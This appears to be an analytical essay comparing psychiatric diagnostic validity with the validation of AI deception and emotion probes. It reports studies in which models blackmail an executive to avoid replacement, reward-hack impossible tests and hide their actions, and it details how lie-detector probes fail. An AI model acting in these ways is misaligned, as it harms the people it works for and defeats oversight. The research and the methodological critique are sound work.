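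If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 30 of the same 100 patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that they agreed on about 15 of those diagnoses, compared with 9 by chance. *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual, gives higher kappas for three other diagnoses: 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder.

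The standard for judging these results had changed. In 1974, Spitzer and Fleiss considered only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory. The DSM-5 trials counted 0.40–0.59 as good and 0.60–0.79 as very good. David Kupfer, who led the work on DSM-5, could therefore tell Psychiatric News (2012), the American Psychiatric Association's newspaper, that most of the diagnoses had "good to very good reliability". Of the diagnoses above, only dementia would have met the 1974 standard. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results came out, had objected to lowering the standard. It cited a study of children's skin lesions that described its own reliability of 0.39–0.43 as "poor".

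The trials used different methods, so the fall since DSM-III doesn't show that the checklists got worse. Regier and colleagues, in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), had two clinicians interview each patient on separate occasions in their usual way, so a patient might mention insomnia to one and not to the other. A fixed list of questions removes some of that variation. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports a kappa of 0.90 for PTSD when interviewers followed a computer script, but only 0.30 for social anxiety disorder, in a sample of 60 people. A kappa therefore describes the whole procedure for assigning labels, including the interview, not just the category.

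In 2025, Boberg and colleagues used written cases instead of interviews, so everyone assessing a case had the same information. They asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to choose from 30 diagnoses. Two doctors agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for many raters, was 0.48. Years of experience made no significant difference. The study did not explicitly instruct doctors to work through the official criteria, so it measures their ordinary judgement more than the criteria themselves.

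Boberg and colleagues wrote one case to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, but 41% of doctors diagnosed obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and only 37% diagnosed schizophrenia. In a typical case of OCD, 92% recognised the disorder. Many doctors apparently gave too much weight to the obsessions in the schizophrenia case and too little to the psychotic symptoms, which take priority under the diagnostic rules. The study also reports that 66% of the diagnoses were accurate, but the correct answers were set by consensus among senior colleagues, so this figure also measures agreement between psychiatrists.

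### Choosing symptoms that raters can agree on

Defining a disorder by its most recognisable symptoms can raise agreement on diagnoses. Eugen Bleuler, who coined the word "schizophrenia", thought its basic symptoms were subtle disturbances that a psychiatrist could detect only by understanding how a patient thought and spoke. Kurt Schneider later listed "first-rank symptoms", mostly particular hallucinations and delusions, which a patient either reports or doesn't. *Psychiatry's contribution to the public stereotype of schizophrenia* argues that this simplicity probably helped Schneider's list to prevail. DSM-III's definition of schizophrenia required, among other things, at least one of six symptoms, five of which were hallucinations or delusions.

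Hollinsworth and colleagues made a similar trade when they replaced "deception" with "knowing falsehood", a narrower concept that is easier to label. This can be worth doing, as long as people remember what the narrower concept leaves out.

Cutoffs also raise agreement, even when they correspond to nothing in nature. Hyman says there is no empirical basis for requiring six months of illness. The tenth edition of the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-10), which most countries used, required only one month. According to Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026), Spitzer said his team required five symptoms for a diagnosis of depression because four seemed too few and six too many.

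Arbitrary rules of this kind can help clinicians who use the same manual agree, even if those using another manual reach different diagnoses. Hyman cites a study that compared DSM-IV with ICD-10 for disorders where both manuals were intended to identify the same patients. Concordance was 83% for a depressive episode, 64% for OCD and only 35% for PTSD, so two clinicians could each apply a different manual correctly and still disagree about most patients with PTSD.

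Strict checklists also leave many patients without a specific diagnosis. Under DSM-IV, clinicians labelled them "not otherwise specified", a catch-all group like those of the taxonomists. Such labels may have accounted for most diagnoses of autism spectrum, eating and personality disorders.

### Whether the categories were valid

Clinicians can agree perfectly on a worthless category. If two clinicians diagnosed a disorder in everyone born on a Monday, their kappa would be 1. But poor agreement does limit validity. When raters' errors are random, a label with reliability $r$ can't have a correlation above $\sqrt{r}$ with anything else. For depression in the DSM-5 trials, the limit would be $\sqrt{0.28}$, or about 0.53. Making a label more reliable raises this limit but doesn't necessarily bring the label's actual correlations closer to it.

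If Robins and Guze were right, family studies should have supported the categories. These studies did show that major disorders run in families. Hyman reports that a sibling of someone with schizophrenia has about a 9% risk of it, compared with 1% in the general population. However, the same families often include people with bipolar disorder and with conditions in between the two. In one Scottish family, relatives who carried the same rearranged chromosome had schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or recurrent major depression. Later studies found that schizophrenia and bipolar disorder share some genetic risk factors but not others. The evidence suggests that the categories correspond to something real but that their boundaries are in the wrong places.

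Overlapping diagnoses suggest the same thing. About half of people with PTSD also have a depressive disorder, according to ISTSS's *The “Middle-Out” Approach to Conceptualizing (and Reconceptualizing) Traumatic Stress*. When most patients with one disorder in a group also qualify for another, the manual may have split a single condition in two, although a patient can have two separate illnesses. A rule in DSM-III partly hid the overlap by barring clinicians from diagnosing a disorder that was "due to" another one. The 1987 revision dropped the rule because clinicians often couldn't tell which disorder came first. Removing it made much more overlap appear in the statistics, even though the patients hadn't changed.

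Checklists can also group together patients who have very different symptoms. With five of nine symptoms required for depression, two patients may have only one in common. Galatzer-Levy and Bryant, in *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, counted the combinations that qualify for PTSD under DSM-5. The manual lists 20 symptoms in four clusters and requires a minimum number from each:

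| Cluster | Symptoms listed | Minimum needed | Qualifying combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-experiencing the event | 5 | 1 | $2^5 - 1 = 31$ |
| Avoidance | 2 | 1 | $2^2 - 1 = 3$ |
| Changes in thinking and mood | 7 | 2 | $2^7 - 1 - 7 = 120$ |
| Arousal and reactivity | 6 | 2 | $2^6 - 1 - 6 = 57$ |

Each cluster's count is the number of possible sets of symptoms minus those with too few symptoms to qualify. Multiplying the four counts gives 636,120 combinations. DSM-IV, with 17 symptoms, allowed 79,794. Two patients who each have the minimum six symptoms may have none in common. For comparison, *Stellate ganglion block treats posttraumatic stress* gives 227 combinations for major depression.

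These totals show that the checklist doesn't guarantee similar patients, but they don't show that the patients have different illnesses. If a doctor diagnosed flu from at least three of ten symptoms, 968 combinations would qualify, all with one viral cause. The count also treats every combination as equally likely, although some may hardly ever occur. To learn whether the patients have different illnesses, researchers need evidence about causes, course or response to treatment.

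### Provisional categories that people treat as real

Most researchers knew the DSM categories were provisional, but Hyman argues that their institutions behaved as if the categories were natural kinds. He calls this reification, or treating a label as a thing. As director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) from 1996 to 2001, he found that grant reviewers and journal editors almost always required DSM diagnoses. Scientists could rarely get money to test whether the categories were right. He was baffled that many genetics projects had collected only enough information to assign a DSM diagnosis, which made it hard to regroup the patients later.

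Reification also delayed the search for treatments. Much of the lasting disability in schizophrenia comes from problems with memory and control of thought, which existing drugs do little to improve. The DSM-IV criteria didn't mention these problems. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, treated the manual as the consensus of the field, so it held that it couldn't recognise them as a target for new drugs on its own authority. NIMH, the FDA, academics and drug companies needed a series of special meetings to find a way around this.

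Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, accepts that the categories are constructs and not accurate descriptions of disease entities. In *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, he adds that mental illness is real and that the categories are the best current attempt to describe it. This position is reasonable, but stating it carefully in the manual does little to stop reification. DSM-IV warned that its categories might not meet legal standards for mental disorder, and Hyman doubts that many users read such warnings.

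In 2003 Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky distinguished the validity of a psychiatric diagnosis from its usefulness. They called a diagnosis valid only if the disorder has a natural boundary, which could be a known difference in cause or a "zone of rarity", where few patients have symptoms midway between two disorders. They called a diagnosis useful if it tells a clinician something substantial about a patient's prospects or likely response to treatment, which it can do without being valid.

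Nassir Ghaemi and Mark Ruffalo reject this compromise in *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (Psychiatric Times, 2026). They compare an unvalidated manual to a dictionary with false definitions, which they consider worse than useless. By their account, researchers in the 1970s had 14 valid diagnoses, and DSM-III then added so many others that about 95% of its list was invalid. But an unvalidated diagnosis may still turn out to be valid. A diagnosis can also be useful without sharp boundaries. Distinguishing bipolar disorder from schizophrenia helps doctors decide whether to prescribe lithium, even though the two disorders share genes and intermediate cases. Ghaemi and Ruffalo have a stronger case when they say that reliability did not lead to the validity DSM-III's developers had hoped for.

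### Starting from mechanisms or from statistics

Two research programmes have tried to replace the checklists with something closer to the structure of mental illness. NIMH launched one of them, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), around 2010. Researchers who follow it start from a function such as fear, reward or working memory, and measure it in several ways, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and patients' own reports. They can recruit people with different diagnoses, or none, and look for shared mechanisms. RDoC is a research framework, so clinicians can't use it to diagnose patients.

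Studies of this kind have produced promising subgroups. One consortium assessed people with psychosis using brain scans, recordings of electrical brain activity, eye-tracking tests and cognitive tests, and identified three "biotypes" that cut across the traditional diagnoses. Patients with low background electrical activity may respond better to the drug clozapine, though this still needs confirmation. Brain imaging also showed that about a quarter of patients with depression had weak activity in regions involved in cognitive control, and these patients did not respond well to standard antidepressants. However, according to Psychiatry at the Margins, the committee planning the next DSM found no biological marker accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, except in Alzheimer's disease.

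Critics of RDoC object that it prioritizes biology before anyone has shown that boundaries based on biology are better, and that it pays too little attention to patients' experiences and circumstances. RDoC also still relies on human-chosen categories, because experts decided at workshops which functions to include.

The other programme, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), starts from symptoms that tend to occur together. Its researchers group these symptoms into narrow dimensions such as fear and distress, and group those into broader ones such as "internalising", which covers much of anxiety and depression. A patient gets a score on each dimension. The researchers use the overlap between diagnoses, which is a problem for the DSM, as evidence for how to build these dimensions.

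Suppose a general tendency to distress has a correlation of 0.8 with low mood and 0.7 with worry. If nothing else links the two symptoms, their correlation with each other will be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. HiTOP's methods infer the tendency from many such correlations. But the two symptoms could also have this correlation because low mood makes people worry, without any shared tendency. The correlations alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, just as an SAE's latents alone aren't enough to determine what the model computes with.

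Psychiatry at the Margins reports that HiTOP's broad dimensions are more stable than DSM categories and have stronger links to outside evidence, and recommends adding HiTOP to the DSM's appendix. Critics, including Haeffel and colleagues (2022), argue that grouping symptoms by how they occur together risks a mistake like classing whales with sharks. HiTOP also can't include symptoms that its questionnaires don't cover. It arguably describes how symptoms cluster better than the DSM does, but it doesn't identify their causes.

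### The next manual

The American Psychiatric Association set up a committee on the DSM's future in 2024 and published its proposals in January 2026. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes an assessment in four parts: the patient's circumstances and functioning, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms such as anxiety that occur across many diagnoses. The committee also suggested changing "Statistical" in the title to "Scientific". By May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) presented the new name as settled. WBHM (2026), a public radio station, reported that the manual is to become an online "living document" but that the association had set no strict timeline.

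Psychiatry at the Margins quotes papers in which the committee concedes that only a minority of patients have "a classic form of one disorder". The committee also accepts that its categories are not natural kinds. It keeps them partly because clinicians have to choose among a limited number of actions, such as prescribing a drug. One proposal would let a clinician record a broad category, such as psychosis, when information is limited, and a specific diagnosis when there is enough. Diagnoses would then not need the same level of detail for every patient.

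Ghaemi and Ruffalo complain that none of this addresses validity, and suggest ranking diagnoses by the strength of their evidence or abandoning the manual. *Psychiatry at the Margins* makes the milder proposal that each diagnosis carry a summary of the evidence on agreement between clinicians, stability over time and ability to predict outcomes. At present the manual makes a well-studied disorder such as schizophrenia and a poorly supported one look equally established. Overseers of AI models could adopt the proposal with little effort by attaching to each concept on their list the evidence that it corresponds to something in the model.

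### What a shared checklist made possible

The checklists did bring a large practical benefit. Before DSM-III, therapists of different schools argued about how to treat mental problems in general. Reliable categories let researchers test particular treatments on particular groups of patients. Trials in Boston and Berlin could recruit patients by the same criteria, and health agencies could compare rates of illness across countries and decades. *Problem-sustaining patterns* credits these categories with helping to establish evidence-based mental healthcare.

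Such comparisons can be useful even if a category combines several illnesses. Suppose that 40% of patients who meet a checklist have illness A and 60% have illness B, and that a drug helps 80% of the first group but only 10% of the second. A trial will correctly show that the drug helps 38% of patients who meet the checklist, which is useful to know when nobody can tell A from B, but this average describes neither group well. In a hospital where the proportions are reversed, the same drug would help 52%, and doctors who agreed perfectly on which patients met the checklist still wouldn't know why the result was different.

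Most real trials enrol patients with a single "pure" diagnosis, who may be a minority of those needing treatment. Hyman notes that when large studies of depression included more typical patients, treatments worked less well for the many who also had symptoms such as anxiety.

An agreed checklist for "deceptive reply" would help overseers in a similar way. Two institutes could test the same model and get comparable rates, or track one developer's models from year to year. But if two models each deceived users in 4% of replies, one might be repeating falsehoods it had learned to associate with a role, while the other was hiding a goal. A training change that fixed the first model could leave the second as deceptive as before.

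## Whether a detector measures the concept it is named after

Even when people agree on which replies are deceptive, a probe trained on their labels can measure something else, much as psychiatrists can agree on a diagnosis that groups several illnesses together. Researchers name a probe after its labels, and training doesn't show whether the name fits what the probe learned. An overseer who concludes from "this deception probe is accurate" that "the model represents deception and acts on it" makes four assumptions. Each can be false even if the other three are true, so each needs its own test.

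| Assumption | How it can fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | The probe learned the task by itself | Train the same probe on meaningless labels |
| The labels mark deception and nothing else | Something else occurs in the same examples | Find examples where the two come apart |
| The direction tracks deception in new settings | The probe relies on quirks of its training data | Try it on unfamiliar data |
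| The model uses the direction | The information is present but idle | Change the activation and watch the behaviour |

### Probes that learn the task by themselves

In the 2010s, researchers often used probes to test whether language models represent grammar. A typical probe predicted a word's part of speech from the model's activation for it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) pointed out that high accuracy might show only that the probe itself had learned the task. If activations identify each word, a flexible probe can memorise which words are nouns, even if the model represents nothing about nouns.

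Their control task gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Words with the same random tag have nothing grammatical in common, so a probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between accuracy on real tags and accuracy on random tags the probe's selectivity. They measured it for a language model called ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
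|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate, but the large network's result is the weakest evidence about ELMo, because that network learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which part of a model seems to represent grammar best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%, compared with 96.6% on the second), but more selective on its second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first).

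*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a weakness in this test. Its probing method learned random tags with 74% accuracy, although other evidence suggested that the method learned little by itself. The explanation was that activations identify words, so a probe can partly recover random tags attached to those words. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe memorised its answers.

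Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an internal state taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using only the position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the control by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so they used more than position.

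### One label that fits two concepts

A probe can also pass a control task by reading real information about the wrong concept. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review a version of this problem in systems that combine a neural network with fixed logical rules. For example, a self-driving car's network reports whether the camera shows a pedestrian or a red light, and a rule tells the car to stop if the network reports either. Training checks only whether the car was right to stop, so it doesn't penalize a network that reports "red light" whenever the camera shows a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

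The rule allows 27 ways to match scenes with reports that produce perfect driving, only one of which gives the reports their intended meanings. There are four possible scenes: an empty road, a red light, a pedestrian, or both a red light and a pedestrian. The network has to report an empty road correctly, or the car would stop for nothing. In each of the other three scenes, the car will stop if the network reports a pedestrian, a red light or both, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations.

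The difference matters if the rules change so that the car may pass a red light in an emergency when no pedestrian is present. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights would then let the car drive at them in an emergency. Adding emergencies to the training, with the car still required to stop for pedestrians, would rule out 23 of the 27 possibilities. The remaining four all report pedestrians correctly and differ only in whether they report a red light when there is also a pedestrian. Training can distinguish between two meanings of a concept only if it includes cases where they lead to different results.

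Deception probes learn from labels for the concept itself, which removes much of this freedom, but two concepts can still share the same labels. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small game to demonstrate this. A prompt tells a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be learning either. With a rival they are always opposites. For any probe, the scores on rival conversations therefore satisfy

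$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{true}}$$

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to the rival every time. A "truth probe" trained on ally conversations then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival ones. By the formula, the same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the true value from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. An overseer who saw only the first probe's 0.006 might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

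The second probe had about twice as many training examples. It may also have read a stored copy of the prompt, which stated the secret value. The experiment still shows that a very low score is poor evidence that information has disappeared. It also shows that a good score on familiar cases doesn't guarantee a good score on others. In another model, two probes that were both perfect on ally conversations scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

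### Truth and deception probes

Early truth probes failed in less contrived settings. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods for reading what a language model believes and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. A probe that separated true from false statements could fail once they added the word "not". Their tests used Meta's LLaMA 30B, according to the shorter post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

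"Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" argues that methods for detecting a model's beliefs from its internal activations would probably fail for conceptual reasons, even if models have beliefs. One such method, by Burns and colleagues, uses no truth labels and looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores, since only one of them can be true. But other properties, such as being stated in most encyclopedias, can also separate a statement from its negation, so the direction it finds may not represent truth.

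Later results looked much better. Jayabahu cites AUROCs of 0.96–0.999 for probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. These probes were trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions and then detected strategic deception in new scenarios. Kretschmar and colleagues soon found other settings in which they failed. Much of what a deception probe measures apparently depends on the wording of the instructions, which may be one reason for the mixed results. When Natarajan and colleagues compared 2,000 deception probes, the system prompt used to produce the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or training statements.

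von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what such probes were tracking. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject well-known facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. After filtering and checking by hand, they had 8,916 responses. They retested eight earlier probes and added one of their own. Some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

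| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

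The first column gives scores for tests in which true answers followed the assistant's prompt and false answers followed a character's prompt, so a probe could score well by recognising the prompt. For the second column, von Klinski and colleagues placed both true and false answers after the character's prompt, and two of these probes scored below chance.

The last column shows whether a probe separates truth from obedience. In one example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, and the exception had reversed readings on several other tests. In ordinary training data, a lie usually goes against the model's training to be honest, so falsehood and disobedience occur together, and the probes seem to have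 learned a mixture of the two.

The new probe avoided this because its training included questions where the instructions required a wrong answer. Its success on a test of the distinction it was trained on is therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the unfamiliar characters is more impressive. But passing such tests rules out only the confusions that somebody thought of. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt.

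Von Klinski and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a lie when a model plays a flat-earther. They compared each answer with what the default assistant would say, because users see the same falsehood whatever role produced it. Ghosh's truth probes mostly followed the role, whereas the new probe mostly followed the assistant. The activations may therefore hold both what the character and what the assistant would affirm, so an overseer who wants to detect what is "true" would need to specify which one they mean.

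A perfect detector of false statements would still miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models can reliably mislead without stating anything false, as the lender's assistant did by omitting fees.

### The shortage of clear examples

Better training data would help, but the most worrying kind of deception, strategic deception, is hard to label. It occurs when a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that labelling an example requires knowing what the model believes and intends, and that researchers lacked examples where both were clear.

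One common deception test casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents beneath the White House. The prompt mentions a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked what job the writer of such prompts probably had, Gemini often guessed AI safety researcher. A novelist who writes a liar's dialogue doesn't deceive the reader, and the same may be true of a model that treats the scene as fiction.

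In another test, the user asks a question about viruses and says that the right answer will help build a biological weapon. The model must reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The test would count the wrong letter as deception, although Gemma had admitted what it was doing.

A prompt may change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was very hard to talk out of this, though it readily dropped more obviously fictional roles. If the prompt did change Gemini's belief, its statement "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie.

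Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these difficulties. Replacing "deception" with "known falsehood" avoids having to determine what the model intends, but not what it believes. Labels based on a model's written reasoning cover only deception that the model writes about, so a detector trained on them might respond to the topic of deception rather than to deception itself. Training a model to deceive produces many examples but doesn't show whether the model deceives on purpose or gives a trained response to a cue.

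Hollinsworth and colleagues successfully detected known falsehoods, which suggests that researchers can overcome the problem of belief in some settings, but their result does not solve the problem of intent.

### A direction for each of 171 emotion words

The same questions apply to emotion words. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and looked for a counterpart to each inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model itself wrote the training examples. For every emotion it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all. It was instructed not to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, so it had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and events.

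Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, starting from the 50th token, and subtracted the average for all emotions:

$$d_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}, \qquad v_e = d_e - P d_e$$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$, $\bar{h}$ is the average across emotions, and $v_e$ is the final direction, called an emotion vector. $P d_e$ is the part of the difference $d_e$ that lies along the main patterns of variation in neutral dialogues. Removing it reduces the influence of things unrelated to emotion.

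Each vector depends partly on which other words are on the list, because the list's average is subtracted from it. Suppose three emotions differ only in how pleasant they are: "happy" at 1, "calm" at 0 and "sad" at −1. Their average is 0, so the vector for "calm" is also 0. Adding "afraid" at −1 lowers the average to −0.25 and raises "calm" to 0.25, which is mildly pleasant, although nothing in the model has changed. Adding one word to a list of 171 would make little difference, but a list weighted towards unpleasant words would shift every vector.

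The vectors passed several checks. Each responded to passages about its emotion in texts unlike the stories. The reading for "terrified" in the model's later layers was higher when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000 mg, though only one digit differed. The vector evidently responded to what the dose meant and not just to alarming words.

To test whether the vectors were related to preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between two activities at a time, covering all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that produced a higher reading for "blissful" tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), while those that produced a higher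 reading for "hostile" tended to have lower scores (−0.74).

Then they steered the model along these vectors while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with another would be chosen about 77% of the time after the first change and 15% after the second. Across 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's original link with preference and its effect when used for steering was 0.85.

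The vectors also affected harmful behaviour. In one scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of the model, because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, the earlier version blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering away from "calm" raised it to 66%. Steering away from "desperate" or towards "calm" reduced it to zero.

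A similar pattern appeared in seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As steering went from strongly against "desperate" to strongly towards it, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70%. The same shift in steering for "calm" lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. Steering towards "desperate" could make the model cheat without any visible emotion in its text, so an overseer who read only the text would have missed the change.

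Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone doesn't explain these effects. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. These differences between emotions are good evidence that the vectors do more than disturb the model in a general way.

### Whether emotions are the right categories

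The arrangement of the vectors also resembled how people rate emotions. The pattern that explained the most variation among the vectors (26%) correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant emotions are. The next (15%) correlated at 0.66 with ratings of intensity. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 with pleasantness in two small open models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used a different method and found dimensions for both pleasantness and intensity in three others.

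However, this arrangement may come from how people use words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated part of the analysis with fixed word vectors such as Word2Vec and GloVe, which assign a word the same numbers in every sentence. He averaged these over stories about 12 emotions, written by another model under the same ban on naming the emotion. A story about desperation can avoid the word and still mention arrest, debt and divorce. The averages separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84–0.88. A vector for the emotion word alone reached 0.75–0.80.

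Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and treated the arrangement only as a check that the vectors made sense. Barenholtz's method can't explain the Tylenol result, where nearly all the words stayed the same, or the steering results. The case that emotion words have counterparts in the model therefore depends mainly on those experiments, which replications haven't yet covered as fully as the arrangement. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), for example, left out the causal tests. It also used recreated stories and code, because the original team had released neither.

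Steering is also limited because directions can overlap. Suppose a model's decision to cheat depends on a direction $u$ for "running out of options", and the vector $v$ for "desperate" has a similarity of 0.6 to $u$. Steering by one unit along $v$ also moves the activation 0.6 units along $u$. The model then cheats more, even though the direction named "desperate" only overlaps with the cause. If researchers had a candidate for $u$, they could steer along $v - 0.6u$, which is at right angles to $u$. If the effect disappeared, $u$ would be the better explanation.

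*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes one such explanation: the model may organise its activations around situations, such as having few options or being watched, and emotion vectors may pick these up because people describe situations in emotional language. The paper draws on Anthropic's published assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which the "desperate" reading rose while the model failed at a task and fell once it found a way forward, even a dishonest one. In one case, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. In other tests, steering towards pleasant emotions increased destructive actions, while steering towards "paranoia" or the personality trait "perfectionist" made the model more careful.

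These results fit Peiris's hypothesis, but they don't rule out emotions. People also feel relieved after choosing a dishonest way out, and are often pleased with a wrong answer. Desperation can change what people do without changing how they speak. "Situation" is also broad enough that one could find a situation to match almost any pattern of readings.

Peiris suggests that a more decisive test would be to take emotion readings from episodes in which Mythos Preview hid its actions. Anthropic's assessment examined such episodes with sparse autoencoders and written descriptions of activations, but reported no emotion readings for them. If latents for concealment were active while none of the emotion readings changed, the emotion vectors would be failing to detect something that matters for safety. The assessment also compared a latent for unsafe code with the emotion vectors, and the ten closest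 had a similarity of only about 0.13. A combination of many emotion vectors might capture more of that latent than any single one does.

The original study also found that, in a conversation, the model represented the current speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion along nearly unrelated directions. The list of words did not contain this distinction, because English uses the same word for an emotion whoever feels it. The model used the same two sets of directions for users, assistants and invented characters. A probe for "afraid" based on the stories mostly follows the current speaker, so it could miss the model's representation of the other person's fear.

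Another experiment shows how easily a detector can be mislabeled, even when it does well on an initial test. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to read a character's lasting emotional state, even when the character hid it or talked about something else. The probe chose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right about 7% of the time. It was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% when the character discussed a neutral topic. But when the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data.

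The study gives good evidence that some emotion words have counterparts inside Claude that influence what it does. It doesn't show that 171 is the right number of emotions, or that emotions are a better basis for oversight than situations. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the same method could extract vectors for concepts such as hunger, and that other representations probably contribute to blackmail and reward hacking.

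### Borrowed psychological terms

Researchers also use psychological terms for patterns of behaviour, without pointing to any direction inside a model. "Scheming", for example, usually means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Some researchers took apes' strings of signs for sentences, but video of the chimpanzee Nim later showed that many of his signs copied those his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues warn that scheming research likewise relies too much on striking anecdotes and is too quick to attribute human traits to models.

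Their warning is strongest where a simpler explanation would predict the same behaviour. Smith and colleagues show what is at stake by adapting a scale of deception from research on animals:

- A stick insect deceives predators by its shape, which it can't switch off.
- An opossum plays dead when threatened, but by instinct.
- A dog may whine at the door because this has previously got it into the garden, whether or not it needs to go out.
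- A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe.

Only the poker player clearly deceives in the sense that "scheming" implies. One could test the dog by seeing whether it changes tactics when its owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, one could test a model by changing what its target knows and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

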